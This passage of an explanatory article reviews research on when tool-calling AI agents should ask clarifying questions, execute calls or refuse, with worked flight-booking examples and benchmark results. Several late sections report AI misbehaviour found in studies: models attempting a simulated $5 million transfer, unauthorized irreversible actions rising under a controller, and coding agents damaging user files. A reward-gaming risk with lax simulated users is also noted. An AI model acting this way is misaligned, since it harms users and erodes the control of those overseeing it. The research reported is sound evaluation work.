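- If there are several `SELECT`, `WHERE` or `HAVING` clauses at the same level, it merges them.
- If there are several `ORDER BY` or `GROUP BY` clauses, it keeps only the first.

Suppose a query lists students, and the user adds a condition on age, which is stored in a separate `info` table. The first rule adds the join, so the user doesn't have to know about that table. The rules keep the query runnable, but it may not mean what the user intended. For example, the third rule could discard a second sorting step that the user adds.

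The alternative is to rewrite the whole query with the user's answer included, as PIIA does. This lets every part adjust to the answer, but it can introduce new errors. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such errors were common and frustrated users.

Function calls have the same problem when their arguments depend on one another. If the agent has already added the number of a flight from Melbourne and the user then changes `from` to Brisbane, the flight number is wrong and the agent has to search again. It should then show the user the new flight before booking, because the user has confirmed the departure city but not the new time or price.

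## Choosing which question to ask

An agent that can ask about any part of a call still has to choose which question to ask first and when to stop. For the flight to Sydney, it could ask about the departure city, the date or both. It can use decision theory to compare these options by estimating how much, on average, the user's answer would improve the action.

### The value of an answer

Suppose the destination is settled. The agent believes the user is leaving from Melbourne with probability 0.60, Brisbane with 0.25 and Perth with 0.15. It takes "Friday" to mean 26 March with probability 0.97 and 2 April with 0.03. If the city and the date are independent, the six possible calls have these probabilities:

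| | 26 March | 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0.582 | 0.018 |
| Brisbane | 0.2425 | 0.0075 |
| Perth | 0.1455 | 0.0045 |

The best call without asking a question is Melbourne on 26 March, which has a 0.582 chance of being right. The *value of information* of a question is the expected probability that the best call after the answer is right, minus the probability that the best call now is right.

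If the agent asks about the city, its best call afterwards uses the city the user names and the date 26 March. That call is right with probability 0.97, so the question is worth 0.97 − 0.582 = 0.388. If the agent asks about the date, it still has to guess Melbourne, and its best call is right with probability 0.60, so the question is worth only 0.60 − 0.582 = 0.018.

The agent can get the same results more quickly from the table. An answer about the city picks out one row, so the agent adds up the largest number in each row and subtracts the largest number in the table: 0.582 + 0.2425 + 0.1455 − 0.582 = 0.388. For the date, it does the same with the columns. The yes-or-no question "Are you leaving from Melbourne?" puts Brisbane and Perth in one group and is worth 0.582 + 0.2425 − 0.582 = 0.2425, less than asking which city the user is leaving from.

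Doubt about one part of a call lowers the value of asking about another part, because the call may still be wrong after the user answers. Once the agent knows the city, the value of asking about the date rises from 0.018 to 0.03.

So far a right call has counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general formula that includes the stakes and the cost of asking:

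net value of q = Σ p(y) · max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)] − c

Here y is a possible answer to question q, U(a) is the value of action a to the user, each maximum is over the available actions, and c is the cost of one question. Suppose a right booking is worth $100 to the user, a wrong one costs $300, and the agent will book something either way. A right booking is then worth $400 more than a wrong one, so the city question is worth 0.388 × $400, or about $155, and the date question is worth $7.20. If each question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, both are worth asking. If the call only looked up fares and a right result was worth $10 more than a wrong one, the date question would be worth 18 cents, and the agent should ask only about the city.

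### How SAGE-Agent chooses

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply the value of information to function calls. Their system, SAGE-Agent, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes candidate calls. It gives each argument a value or marks it as unknown.
2. The agent multiplies the certainties of the arguments to get a certainty for each candidate. An argument with a value has a certainty of 1. An unknown argument with *n* possible values has a certainty of 1/*n*, and one with unlimited possible values has 0.0001. If the best candidate reaches a set threshold, the agent runs it.
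3. Otherwise, the model writes several questions and lists the arguments that each one is about.
4. The agent scores each question by its value of information, minus 0.5 for every time it has already asked about one of those arguments.
5. If the best score is less than a tenth of the best candidate's certainty, or the agent has reached its limit on questions, it runs the best candidate. Otherwise it asks the question.
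6. The answer narrows the possible values, and the agent returns to step 2. For example, "not business class" leaves economy and premium.

If a call fails when it runs, the agent tries to repair it or asks the user about the error.

Suppose the model marks the departure city as unknown and the airline flies from 20 cities. The call has a certainty of 1 × 1 × 1/20 = 0.05. If the agent treats the cities as 20 equally likely candidates, asking about the city is worth 20 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.95, so it asks. If the user replies "from home", none of the cities is ruled out. With the penalty for repetition, a second question about the city scores 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is still high enough for the agent to ask. A third would score −0.05, so the agent would run its best candidate, with only a 1-in-20 chance of having the right city. The penalty limits repeated questions, but the procedure has no step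 for giving up on the call.

Suri and colleagues also state that successive questions bring diminishing returns, but their proof is about entropy. When value is measured in probability, the date question in the flight example is an exception, because it becomes more valuable after the agent learns the city. An agent that measures value this way may therefore stop too early if it stops once no single question is worth much.

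### Results on ClarifyBench

To test SAGE-Agent, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a benchmark of conversations about documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and computer files. It has 92 tools and three kinds of request:

- Explicit requests contain all the information the agent needs.
- Ambiguous requests leave some of it out.
- Infeasible requests would cause an error if the agent followed them literally.

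To make ambiguous requests about documents, they took calls that had worked, hid up to three arguments, and had GPT-4o write five versions of the request without them. A human annotator chose the best version. A language model plays the user and often makes further requests later in the conversation. (The paper gives a total of 716 tasks, but its counts for the three kinds add up to 652.)

One baseline, from *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025), generates possible solutions to the task and picks the question with the highest *information gain*, the expected drop in entropy once the agent knows the answer. The other baselines rely on prompts. ReAct is a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, here with a tool for asking questions. ProCOT prompts the model to look for ambiguities first, and the schema-aware version of ReAct includes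 details of the tools' arguments in the prompt.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o. Coverage here is the share of tool calls that were correct, including their arguments.

| Agent | Ambiguous: coverage | Questions | Explicit: coverage | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| ProCOT | 54.3% | 2.07 | 67.0% | 2.14 |
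| Schema-aware ReAct | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

SAGE-Agent made the most correct calls and asked the fewest questions. The same was true on infeasible requests and when a smaller open model replaced GPT-4o.

The reduction in questions is more certain than the gain in coverage. The reported spread in coverage between tasks was more than 20 points for every agent. If that spread is a standard deviation over the 213 ambiguous tasks, the 4-point lead over schema-aware ReAct has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. The lead over plain ReAct is 16.9 points, but adding the schema to ReAct's prompt accounts for 12.8 of them, so a developer could get most of the improvement in coverage just by describing the arguments properly.

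The penalty for repeated questions only partly explains why SAGE-Agent asks fewer questions than the baselines. On a sample of tasks, the penalty cut the number of questions by 18% to 27%, depending on the kind of request, and coverage changed by less than 3%. Without it, SAGE-Agent would probably still have asked fewer questions than any of the baselines.

Better questions would not fix most of the remaining errors. SAGE-Agent got more than a quarter of its calls wrong even when the request was complete.

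### What the certainty score misses

The score in step 2 depends on the language model marking an argument as unknown. If the model writes `from="Melbourne"` when nothing the user said supports it, that argument gets a certainty of 1. If the other arguments are also filled in, the whole call gets a certainty of 1, and SAGE-Agent runs it without asking. The model's mistakes can therefore affect the score, although Suri and colleagues say that their method cleanly separates specification uncertainty from model uncertainty. Since many models invent missing values, SAGE-Agent would benefit from a detector that marks unsupported arguments as unknown before scoring.

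The score also depends on the number of possible values, not on which ones users usually want. Suppose the tool has a `seat` argument with 180 possible values, and the user has mentioned neither a seat nor a departure city. There are 3,600 combinations of seat and city, each with a certainty of 1/3,600. Asking about the seat is worth 179/3,600, or about 0.05, and asking about the city is worth 19/3,600, or about 0.005. Choosing between these two questions, SAGE-Agent would ask about the seat, although the city matters far more to most people.

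Multiplying the certainties treats the arguments as independent, which can make the agent undervalue a question that settles two of them at once. For example, a user may be equally likely to want a flight from Melbourne on 26 March or one from Brisbane on 2 April. Asking about the date also settles the city, so the question is worth 0.5. An agent that assumes independence counts four equally likely calls, values the question at 0.25, and then asks a needless second question about the city. SAGE-Agent can avoid some of these mistakes if it knows how the arguments are linked, because an answer about one can then narrow the options for another.

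SAGE-Agent still asks about one unnecessary question per task when the request is already complete. This is about half as many as the baselines ask, and Suri and colleagues describe it as close to the ideal of zero. One likely reason for the unnecessary question is that the first question about any argument carries no penalty. Another is that the formula, as written, includes optional arguments, so an empty free-text field can make a complete call look very uncertain.

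The users were simulated, as in most tests of clarification. The program playing the user had access to the correct call for the current request and was instructed to answer exactly the question the agent asked. Real people would probably benefit less, as they did with MISP and DialSQL.

### A retest by another group

In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran SAGE-Agent with two newer open models. One of their tests was When2Call, a 2025 benchmark by Ross and colleagues in which a model must decide whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for more information or say that it can't help. ToolSandbox tests agents in longer conversations, where their actions change the state of the system.

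| Test | 4B model alone | With SAGE-Agent | 8B model alone | With SAGE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, accuracy | 69.4% | 73.4% | 45.2% | 71.9% |
| Berkeley function calling, version 4 | 38.6 | 41.2 | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| ToolSandbox, overall | 52.9 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| ToolSandbox, missing information | 90.8 | 71.1 | 94.9 | 83.5 |

SAGE-Agent helped on the first two tests, especially with the larger model on When2Call. On ToolSandbox it made no difference overall. It raised scores on tasks that required several tool calls but lowered them on tasks with missing information, the cases it was designed for. The models may have filled in the missing values when they proposed candidate calls, which would have led SAGE-Agent to treat those values as certain. Zhou and colleagues were comparing SAGE-Agent with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully, but their results are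 still a reason to doubt that the ClarifyBench gains carry over to other tasks.

### Training a model to decide when to ask

Suri and colleagues also used their certainty score in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. They used about 9,000 training examples from When2Call. They multiplied the reward for correctly calling a tool by the certainty of the call, and the reward for correctly asking a question by one minus that certainty, whereas an ordinary reward treats every correct decision alike. With 20 possible departure cities, the model would receive 95% of the full reward for correctly asking about the city.

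This raised accuracy on When2Call from 36.5% to 65.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 36.7% to 62.9% for one with 7 billion. With the ordinary reward, the larger model reached only 45.1%. Each trained version's score comes from the best of three runs, so a typical run would probably score somewhat lower.

Training on these decisions can damage a model's confidence scores. Zhou and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the text it writes. Before training, their 4-billion-parameter model tended to have higher perplexity when its decision was wrong, and the perplexity distributions for right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5%. After training with an ordinary reward, they overlapped by 70.2%. Accuracy on When2Call rose from 69.4% to 72.5%, but the model had become confident in its mistakes. Its ToolSandbox score fell from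 52.9 to 39.4.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, TRUST, gives a larger reward when the model's perplexity is lower for the correct decision than for a wrong one. TRUST kept the overlap at 35.3% and raised accuracy to 80.8% and the ToolSandbox score to 56.4. The reward that Suri and colleagues use depends on which arguments the model leaves open, so it does not directly keep token probabilities informative. That could be a problem for an agent that also uses those probabilities to find uncertain arguments, although Zhou and colleagues measured only the confidence of whole decisions, not of individual arguments.

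### Rewarding questions for the information they bring

Other researchers reward a question according to how much the user's reply helps. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, define the gain from a reply as

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.80, the gain is log 4, or 1.39. The main test uses questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table covers 2018 and 2019. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" brings a useful reply. Asking for "more context" only makes the user repeat the question, so the gain is small.

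This reward teaches a model what to ask but does much less to teach it when to ask, because a conversation without a question has no reply to score. Li and colleagues therefore added a second reward of +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and −0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or asking about a clear one. They then removed each reward in turn. F1 here measures the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one.

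| Training reward, besides answer quality | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 |
| Second reward only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 |

Without the second reward, the model missed most of the ambiguous requests. With both rewards, it still asked a question on about a quarter of the clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its questions would have been unnecessary. The method also needs training data in which someone has marked each request as clear or ambiguous. Each result comes from a single training run.

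*InfoPO* (2026) measures gain by how much the user's reply changes the probability of the agent's next action. This part of the reward doesn't require the correct answer, so it is easier to apply to agents. But a misleading reply can change the next action as much as a helpful one, so the method also needs a reward for completing the task.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. After each tool call, this clarifier reads the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward is the increase in the average log-probability of the tokens that describe the user's true goal. Silence earns 0 and an unhelpful question can earn a negative reward, which gives the clarifier some incentive to stay silent.

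They tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with requests that left out details. The table shows the results for one agent with 8 billion parameters.

| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Small model, untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained to please a model that judges questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
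| None, but the agent gets the full request | 18.0% | 0 |

The trained clarifier recovered nearly all the success the agent lost by not having the full request. But that loss was small, because this agent failed 82% of the tasks even with the full request. The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. The airline results again come from only 50 tasks.

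In practice, an answer can make the expected result worse, although in theory it can't, because the agent could always ignore it. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, average success rose from about 15% to over 21% and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the longer conversation distracts the agent.

The two studies differ on which model should measure the gain. Li and colleagues use a frozen copy, because otherwise the standard changes as the model learns. When they used the model in training, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. Deng and colleagues use the model in training, and the reward rose steadily. The tasks and training methods differed, so it isn't clear which choice is safer in general. Deng and colleagues also found that the simulated user mattered. If it revealed the goal in response to vague questions, the clarifier could earn rewards without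 learning to ask good ones, so they used a strict version that answered only specific, relevant questions.

### Counting the user's time

Information gain can favor a question whose answer wouldn't change the action. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the trip to Sydney is for work or pleasure, each is equally likely, and the booking would be the same either way. The information gain about what the user has in mind is log 2, or 0.69, for asking about the purpose and only 0.13 for asking about the date. But learning the purpose can't improve the booking, so the value of asking about it is 0.

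Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their agent, REVOIR, keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user wants. For each question it considers, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the penalty for asking, which rises when the messages get long.

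One variant of REVOIR maximizes information gain, and another keeps asking questions until its entropy is low enough. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR in answer quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR.

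REVOIR did substantially better when it updated its beliefs about each preference separately instead of treating them as one combined guess, which supports SAGE-Agent's assumption of independence. This simplification may be reasonable when parts are only loosely related, such as milk and the order of serving, but it is riskier for a departure city and a flight number.

Dong and colleagues use a similar calculation with a fixed penalty per question. In one of their tests, an agent chooses among three flights after seeing five of the user's past choices, and it can ask about preferences such as price or number of stops. Across their tasks, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. The method also responded to the stakes, since with the same penalty per question, it kept asking about a medical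 diagnosis for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on a mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis, after subtracting this penalty.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
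| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the best policy was never to ask, but the agent asked anyway, so it must have overestimated the value of the answers. The calculation relies on the language model's stated probabilities for each possibility, which Dong and colleagues found were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diagnoses. They call the method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the value of a right action and the penalty for a question. The researchers also supplied the list of possible questions.

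These agents differ from SAGE-Agent on the two weakest points of its score. They estimate which options the user is likely to want instead of counting them, and they penalize the first question as well as repeats. But their probabilities come from a language model and may be wrong, while SAGE-Agent's count of open arguments is easy to check. Neither study uses SAGE-Agent as a baseline or tests ordinary function calls with named arguments, so there is no direct evidence that their approach would do better on the flight booking.

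Simply telling an agent that the user is busy has some effect. *LHAW* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user. When the user was a supervisor waiting to answer questions, the agent completed 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks. When the user was an executive whose time was costly, it completed 56%, but each question helped more (an improvement of 0.13 compared with 0.09). More reasoning doesn't seem to replace weighing the burden of asking. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, standard agents generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, and their answers did not consistently improve.

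### When the user can correct the agent

Most of these methods assume that the conversation ends when the agent acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version in which the user could correct a wrong answer. A correction also gives the agent information, so the agent may do better to act on its best guess and let the user respond. With a small model, REVOIR asked fewer questions in this version and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more.

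This test again used simulated users, although human annotators agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with another.

For the flight, an agent could show a draft booking from Melbourne on 26 March and let the user change either detail. If the user accepts it, one message settles both doubts. This works because the user can correct a wrong guess in a few seconds. It would not work if the agent bought a non-refundable ticket and then waited for a correction, because the fare could not be recovered.

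## Refusing the action or asking about one argument

An agent about to buy a non-refundable ticket can execute the call, refuse it, or first ask about one argument. The best choice depends on how likely the call is to be right, how much harm a wrong call would do, and how much of the doubt a single answer would remove.

### The threshold for executing a call

Suppose a right call is worth G to the user, a wrong call costs L, and refusing is worth 0. If the call has probability p of being right, executing it is worth on average

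pG − (1 − p)L

This is greater than 0 when

p > L / (G + L)

If a right call gains 1 and a wrong call loses 9, the threshold is 0.9. A call with a 0.95 chance of being right has an expected value of 0.5, and one with a 0.80 chance has an expected value of −1, so the agent should execute the first and refuse the second. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold falls to 0.5.

Refusing usually leaves the user worse off too, because they still have to get the job done. If every refusal carries a penalty of 0.5, the threshold in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.85. The rule also requires calibrated confidence, since an overconfident agent will execute calls it should refuse.

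Subramani and colleagues used this rule to test confidence scores on function calls. Their measure, *expected tool-calling utility*, is the average value per request when the agent executes every call scored above the threshold and refuses the rest. They also developed a score called MICE (model-internal confidence estimation). A language model processes text in layers, and software can decode the call that each layer would have produced. MICE measures how similar each layer's version is to the final call, and a classifier combines these similarities with the product of the token probabilities. The idea is that a call that forms gradually is more trustworthy than one that changes sharply in the last few layers.

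The classifier learned from 1,500 labelled calls to 50 tools. The table shows its results on another 750 calls, for the version of MICE that did best.

| Model | Confidence score | Utility, loss of 1 | Utility, loss of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Product of token probabilities | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| | Product, recalibrated | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Product of token probabilities | −0.129 | −0.579 |
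| | Product, recalibrated | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Product of token probabilities | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| | Product, recalibrated | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.071 | 0.013 |

An agent that never acts scores 0. With a loss of 9, the unadjusted product scored well below 0, and even MICE scored barely above it. A version of MICE whose classifier was trained without data on the tool in question scored between −0.008 and −0.068.

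These were small models, and their scores at a very low loss suggest that they got only about 30% to 40% of the calls exactly right. A perfect confidence score would therefore have yielded a value of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. An agent that can only execute or refuse gets almost none of that value when the loss from an error is high, which is a good reason to look for another option.

### One doubtful argument or three

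If a wrong booking carries a loss of 9, the call to book the flight to Sydney falls well short of the threshold, with a chance of about 0.57 of being right. Executing it would lose 3.3 on average, so refusing is better. If the user first names the departure city, the chance rises to 0.98 × 0.97, or 0.951, and executing the call is worth 0.506 on average. Asking is therefore better than refusing as long as the question inconveniences the user by less than about half the value of a right booking.

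The call whose three arguments each have a 0.83 chance of being right also has a whole-action confidence of 0.57, but one answer raises it only to 0.69. Executing the call would then lose 2.1 on average, so refusing is still better. A second answer raises the confidence to 0.83, which isn't enough either. The agent would have to ask about all three arguments, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for each question is less than a third of the gain.

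The size of the loss matters as much as the distribution of doubt. These are the values for the flight call, before subtracting the cost of the question:

| Loss if wrong | Threshold | Execute now | Ask about the city, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.30 | 0.51 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −7.59 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −41.96 | −3.94 |

When the loss is 99, even the small doubts about the destination and the date are enough to rule out the booking. The agent has to resolve those doubts as well or refuse.

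Asking about the wrong argument can be worse than not asking. Suppose the agent asks about the destination by mistake and then executes the call. The user confirms that they mean Sydney in Australia, but the departure city is still a guess. The chance of a right booking is 0.60 × 0.97, or 0.582, and the agent expects to lose about 3.2. If it picks the right argument with probability q, asking and then executing is worth

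0.506q − 3.18(1 − q)

which is above 0 only if q is greater than about 0.86. That is a demanding standard. The Latent Critic, the most accurate detector of ungrounded arguments described earlier, named exactly the right ones 83.8% of the time on the easier of its two test sets.

The agent can protect itself by checking the threshold again after it gets the answer. At 0.582 it would refuse, and the mistake would waste only one question. But this works only if its scores still reflect the doubt about the city. An agent that asked about the destination because it was overconfident about `from="Melbourne"` would probably be overconfident about the finished call too.

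These calculations assume that errors in the arguments are independent and that the user answers truthfully. The first assumption matters little here, because the chance that both the destination and the date are right is between 0.95 and 0.97 however the errors are related. The second matters more, because if the user's answer about the city is right less than about 94.7% of the time, the probability that the whole call is correct stays below 0.9 and the agent should still refuse.

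### When a bad question is worse than a guess

A block-building benchmark shows how much the quality of the answers matters. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (Whitten, Chen and Baddam, 2026) describes an agent that builds structures from written instructions, many of which omit a color or block count. The agent earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one and loses 5 for asking a question.

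A guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of 20p − 10 points. If the answer to a question guarantees a correct structure, asking scores 10 − 5 = 5 points. The agent should therefore ask when p is below 0.75 and guess when it is higher. The benchmark doesn't let the agent refuse, but under this scoring a good question would score higher than refusing.

The agent's best guess at a missing number of blocks was right about 65% of the time. Guessing was therefore worth 3 points on average, low enough that the agent asked instead. But the answers came from another language model, which had the coordinates of the finished structure but not the instruction. When the agent asked how many blocks should be in "the stack", the other model couldn't identify the stack and gave the wrong number 23% of the time. If a wrong answer leads to a wrong structure, asking such a question is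 worth only 20 × 0.77 − 15 = 0.4 points, compared with 3 for guessing. Asking would break even with guessing if 90% of the answers were right.

Whitten and colleagues fixed this by having the agent name the color of the stack in its question. It built 94.6% of the structures correctly with questions and 76.7% without them. More than half of the remaining errors came from wrong information in the answers.

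### Asking people to confirm the whole program

An agent can also describe the entire action and ask the user to confirm it, instead of asking about one part. *Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) compared this with refusal in an early study of requests to a digital assistant. The study used 100 programs in which a model had low confidence, and two-thirds of them were wrong. A second model turned each program back into an ordinary request, and three people judged by majority vote whether it matched what the user had asked for.

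| Policy | Right programs executed | Wrong programs executed | Not executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Refuse below a tuned confidence threshold | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| Execute if people confirm the paraphrase | 31 | 37 | 32 |
| Translate the confirmed paraphrase into a new program | 40 | 28 | 32 |

The tuned threshold cut wrong executions from 67 to 16, but coverage fell to 0.32. Asking for confirmation raised coverage to 0.68. Translating the confirmed paraphrase again helped further, possibly because the paraphrase lacked the original request's typos and odd phrasing.

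People accepted 31 of the 33 correct programs, but they also accepted 37 of the 67 incorrect ones, partly because two programs that do slightly different things can have nearly identical paraphrases.

The best policy again depends on how the loss weighs wrong programs against right ones. If a right program earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the last policy scores 12, the tuned threshold scores 0 and executing everything scores −34. If a wrong program loses more than about 1.4 points, refusing all 100 requests is better than every policy in the table. These programs were unusually error-prone, so the penalty at which refusing everything becomes best would be higher for ordinary requests.

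Giving people more options didn't help in a second study, where they saw up to ten paraphrases of different candidate programs and either chose one or rewrote the request. Among the 93 requests where they chose from the list, their choices corrected five wrong programs but replaced four right ones with wrong ones. People have to search a list of whole-program descriptions for small differences. A question such as "Are you leaving from Melbourne or Brisbane?" makes the difference clear, but the study didn't test questions about single parts of a program with real people.

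### Asking about one table or refusing the query

Chen and colleagues more closely compared asking about one part of an action with refusing the whole action. When their system flags its choice of table or column for a query as possibly wrong, it can refuse, consult a second model, or ask a person whether that table or column is relevant. The table shows the outcomes for 100 questions from BIRD under each policy, counting only the choice of database tables. The last column applies a gain of 1 and a loss of 9.

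| At a suspected error | Right | Wrong | Refused | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue anyway | 79.7 | 20.3 | 0 | −103 |
| Refuse | 67.4 | 0.8 | 31.9 | 61 |
| Let a second model decide whether to refuse | 78.9 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 7 |
| Ask a person | 96.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 69 |

Asking produced far more right answers than refusing, but also about four times as many wrong ones. Its advantage was about 8 per 100 questions before counting the interruptions, which affected about a third of the questions. Asking is therefore better only if the harm from each interruption is less than about a quarter of the benefit of a right answer. If the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 13 times that benefit, refusing is better even when interruptions do no harm. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the system chose tables and columns together when it asked for help and separately when it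 refused.

In a separate 100-question study, ten people who had never used SQL helped the system choose the right tables 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.3% for ten people who knew SQL. At a loss of 9, the beginners' result would score about 62, almost the same as refusing. On the hardest questions, only 89% of the beginners' answers about columns were right. They had to read the database's technical description, and few people would know that a column called "T-BIL" holds total bilirubin, a blood test result. Clearer questions could therefore change which policy scores higher.

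Fixing one part of a query also doesn't fix the others. With human help on tables and columns, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 64.7% of the BIRD questions correctly, close to the 66.2% it reached when given a perfect list of tables and columns. More than a third of its queries were still wrong, so an agent that executes every query once a question has settled one part of it would still make many mistakes.

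### How often to intervene

By trying every option from the same decision points in *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu and colleagues could also compare fixed policies. They scored each action by whether the task succeeded, minus the cost of the interactions and a penalty for any unauthorized irreversible action. These are the results relative to the best single kind of action on each set of test tasks:

| Policy | Difference in score |
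|---|---|
| Always look something up | −0.007 |
| Always make a reversible change | −0.039 |
| Always ask the user | −0.165 |
| Always make an irreversible change | −0.210 |

Always asking was nearly as bad as always committing. The agent can look up a lot of information in these tasks, so many of the questions were probably unnecessary.

A controller could choose well at each step and still lower the overall score. When a trained controller overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, the score fell by 0.071. When the controller handed back control after making the same choice three times in a row, it intervened at 23% of decision points and the score rose by 0.034. Across nine sets of rules, those that intervened more often tended to do worse. An adapted version of SAGE-Agent's rule for choosing questions intervened every time and scored 0.15 below the controller.

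Despite the improvement, unauthorized irreversible actions became more common in every test for which the paper reports them. The study didn't include refusal as an option, so it can't show whether refusing would have prevented these actions.

### When an answer about an argument can't help

Refusing the action is better than asking about one argument when no argument is the main source of the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent is only 85% sure that the user wants it to buy a ticket and not just look up the fare. Even if the user settled every argument of `book_flight`, the call would have a 0.85 chance of being right, which is below the threshold of 0.9. The agent can ask whether the user wants to buy, but if nobody is available to answer, it should refuse.

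Some requests are impossible, for example because the agent has no tool for the job. *TrustSQL* (2024) scores text-to-SQL systems on a set of questions, half of which have no valid query. A system that refuses every question therefore gets 50 points out of 100, however heavily the benchmark penalizes errors. For factual questions, *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells a model to abstain if it can't give a reliable answer under any plausible reading of the question. In that case, asking the user what they meant would only delay the refusal.

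In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when to hold back. They built 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing tool, a failed tool or two contradictory instructions, and the agent should complete one task and hold back on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pairs right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models released by spring 2026, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks they should have completed and held back in only 59% of the others. They got the most pairs right when a necessary tool was missing (67%) and the fewest when sources contradicted each other (28%). The benchmark counts both a refusal and a clarifying question as holding back, so it shows when an agent shouldn't act but not which of the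 two responses is better.

The case for refusal is strongest when an action can't be undone, but the models refused about as often when the task would change something (63% of responses) as when it would only retrieve information (62%). Three models tried to make a simulated transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

Agents can appear more cautious when they judge an action than when they take one. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to go ahead. The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, although about half of the scenarios testing reversibility or stakes also changed something else. All ten models asked the user less often when they had to carry out the tasks themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 4.2% of the time, compared with 47.5%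 when it only judged the action.

Three of these models followed explicit written rules with at least 97% accuracy. A developer who wants an agent to refuse certain irreversible actions should therefore write that as a rule, and preferably have software enforce it, instead of relying on the model's judgment.

### Users who approve without reading

Asking for approval makes an action safer only if the user pays attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In another 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval can come from habit or fatigue, so an agent shouldn't treat it as evidence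 of trust.

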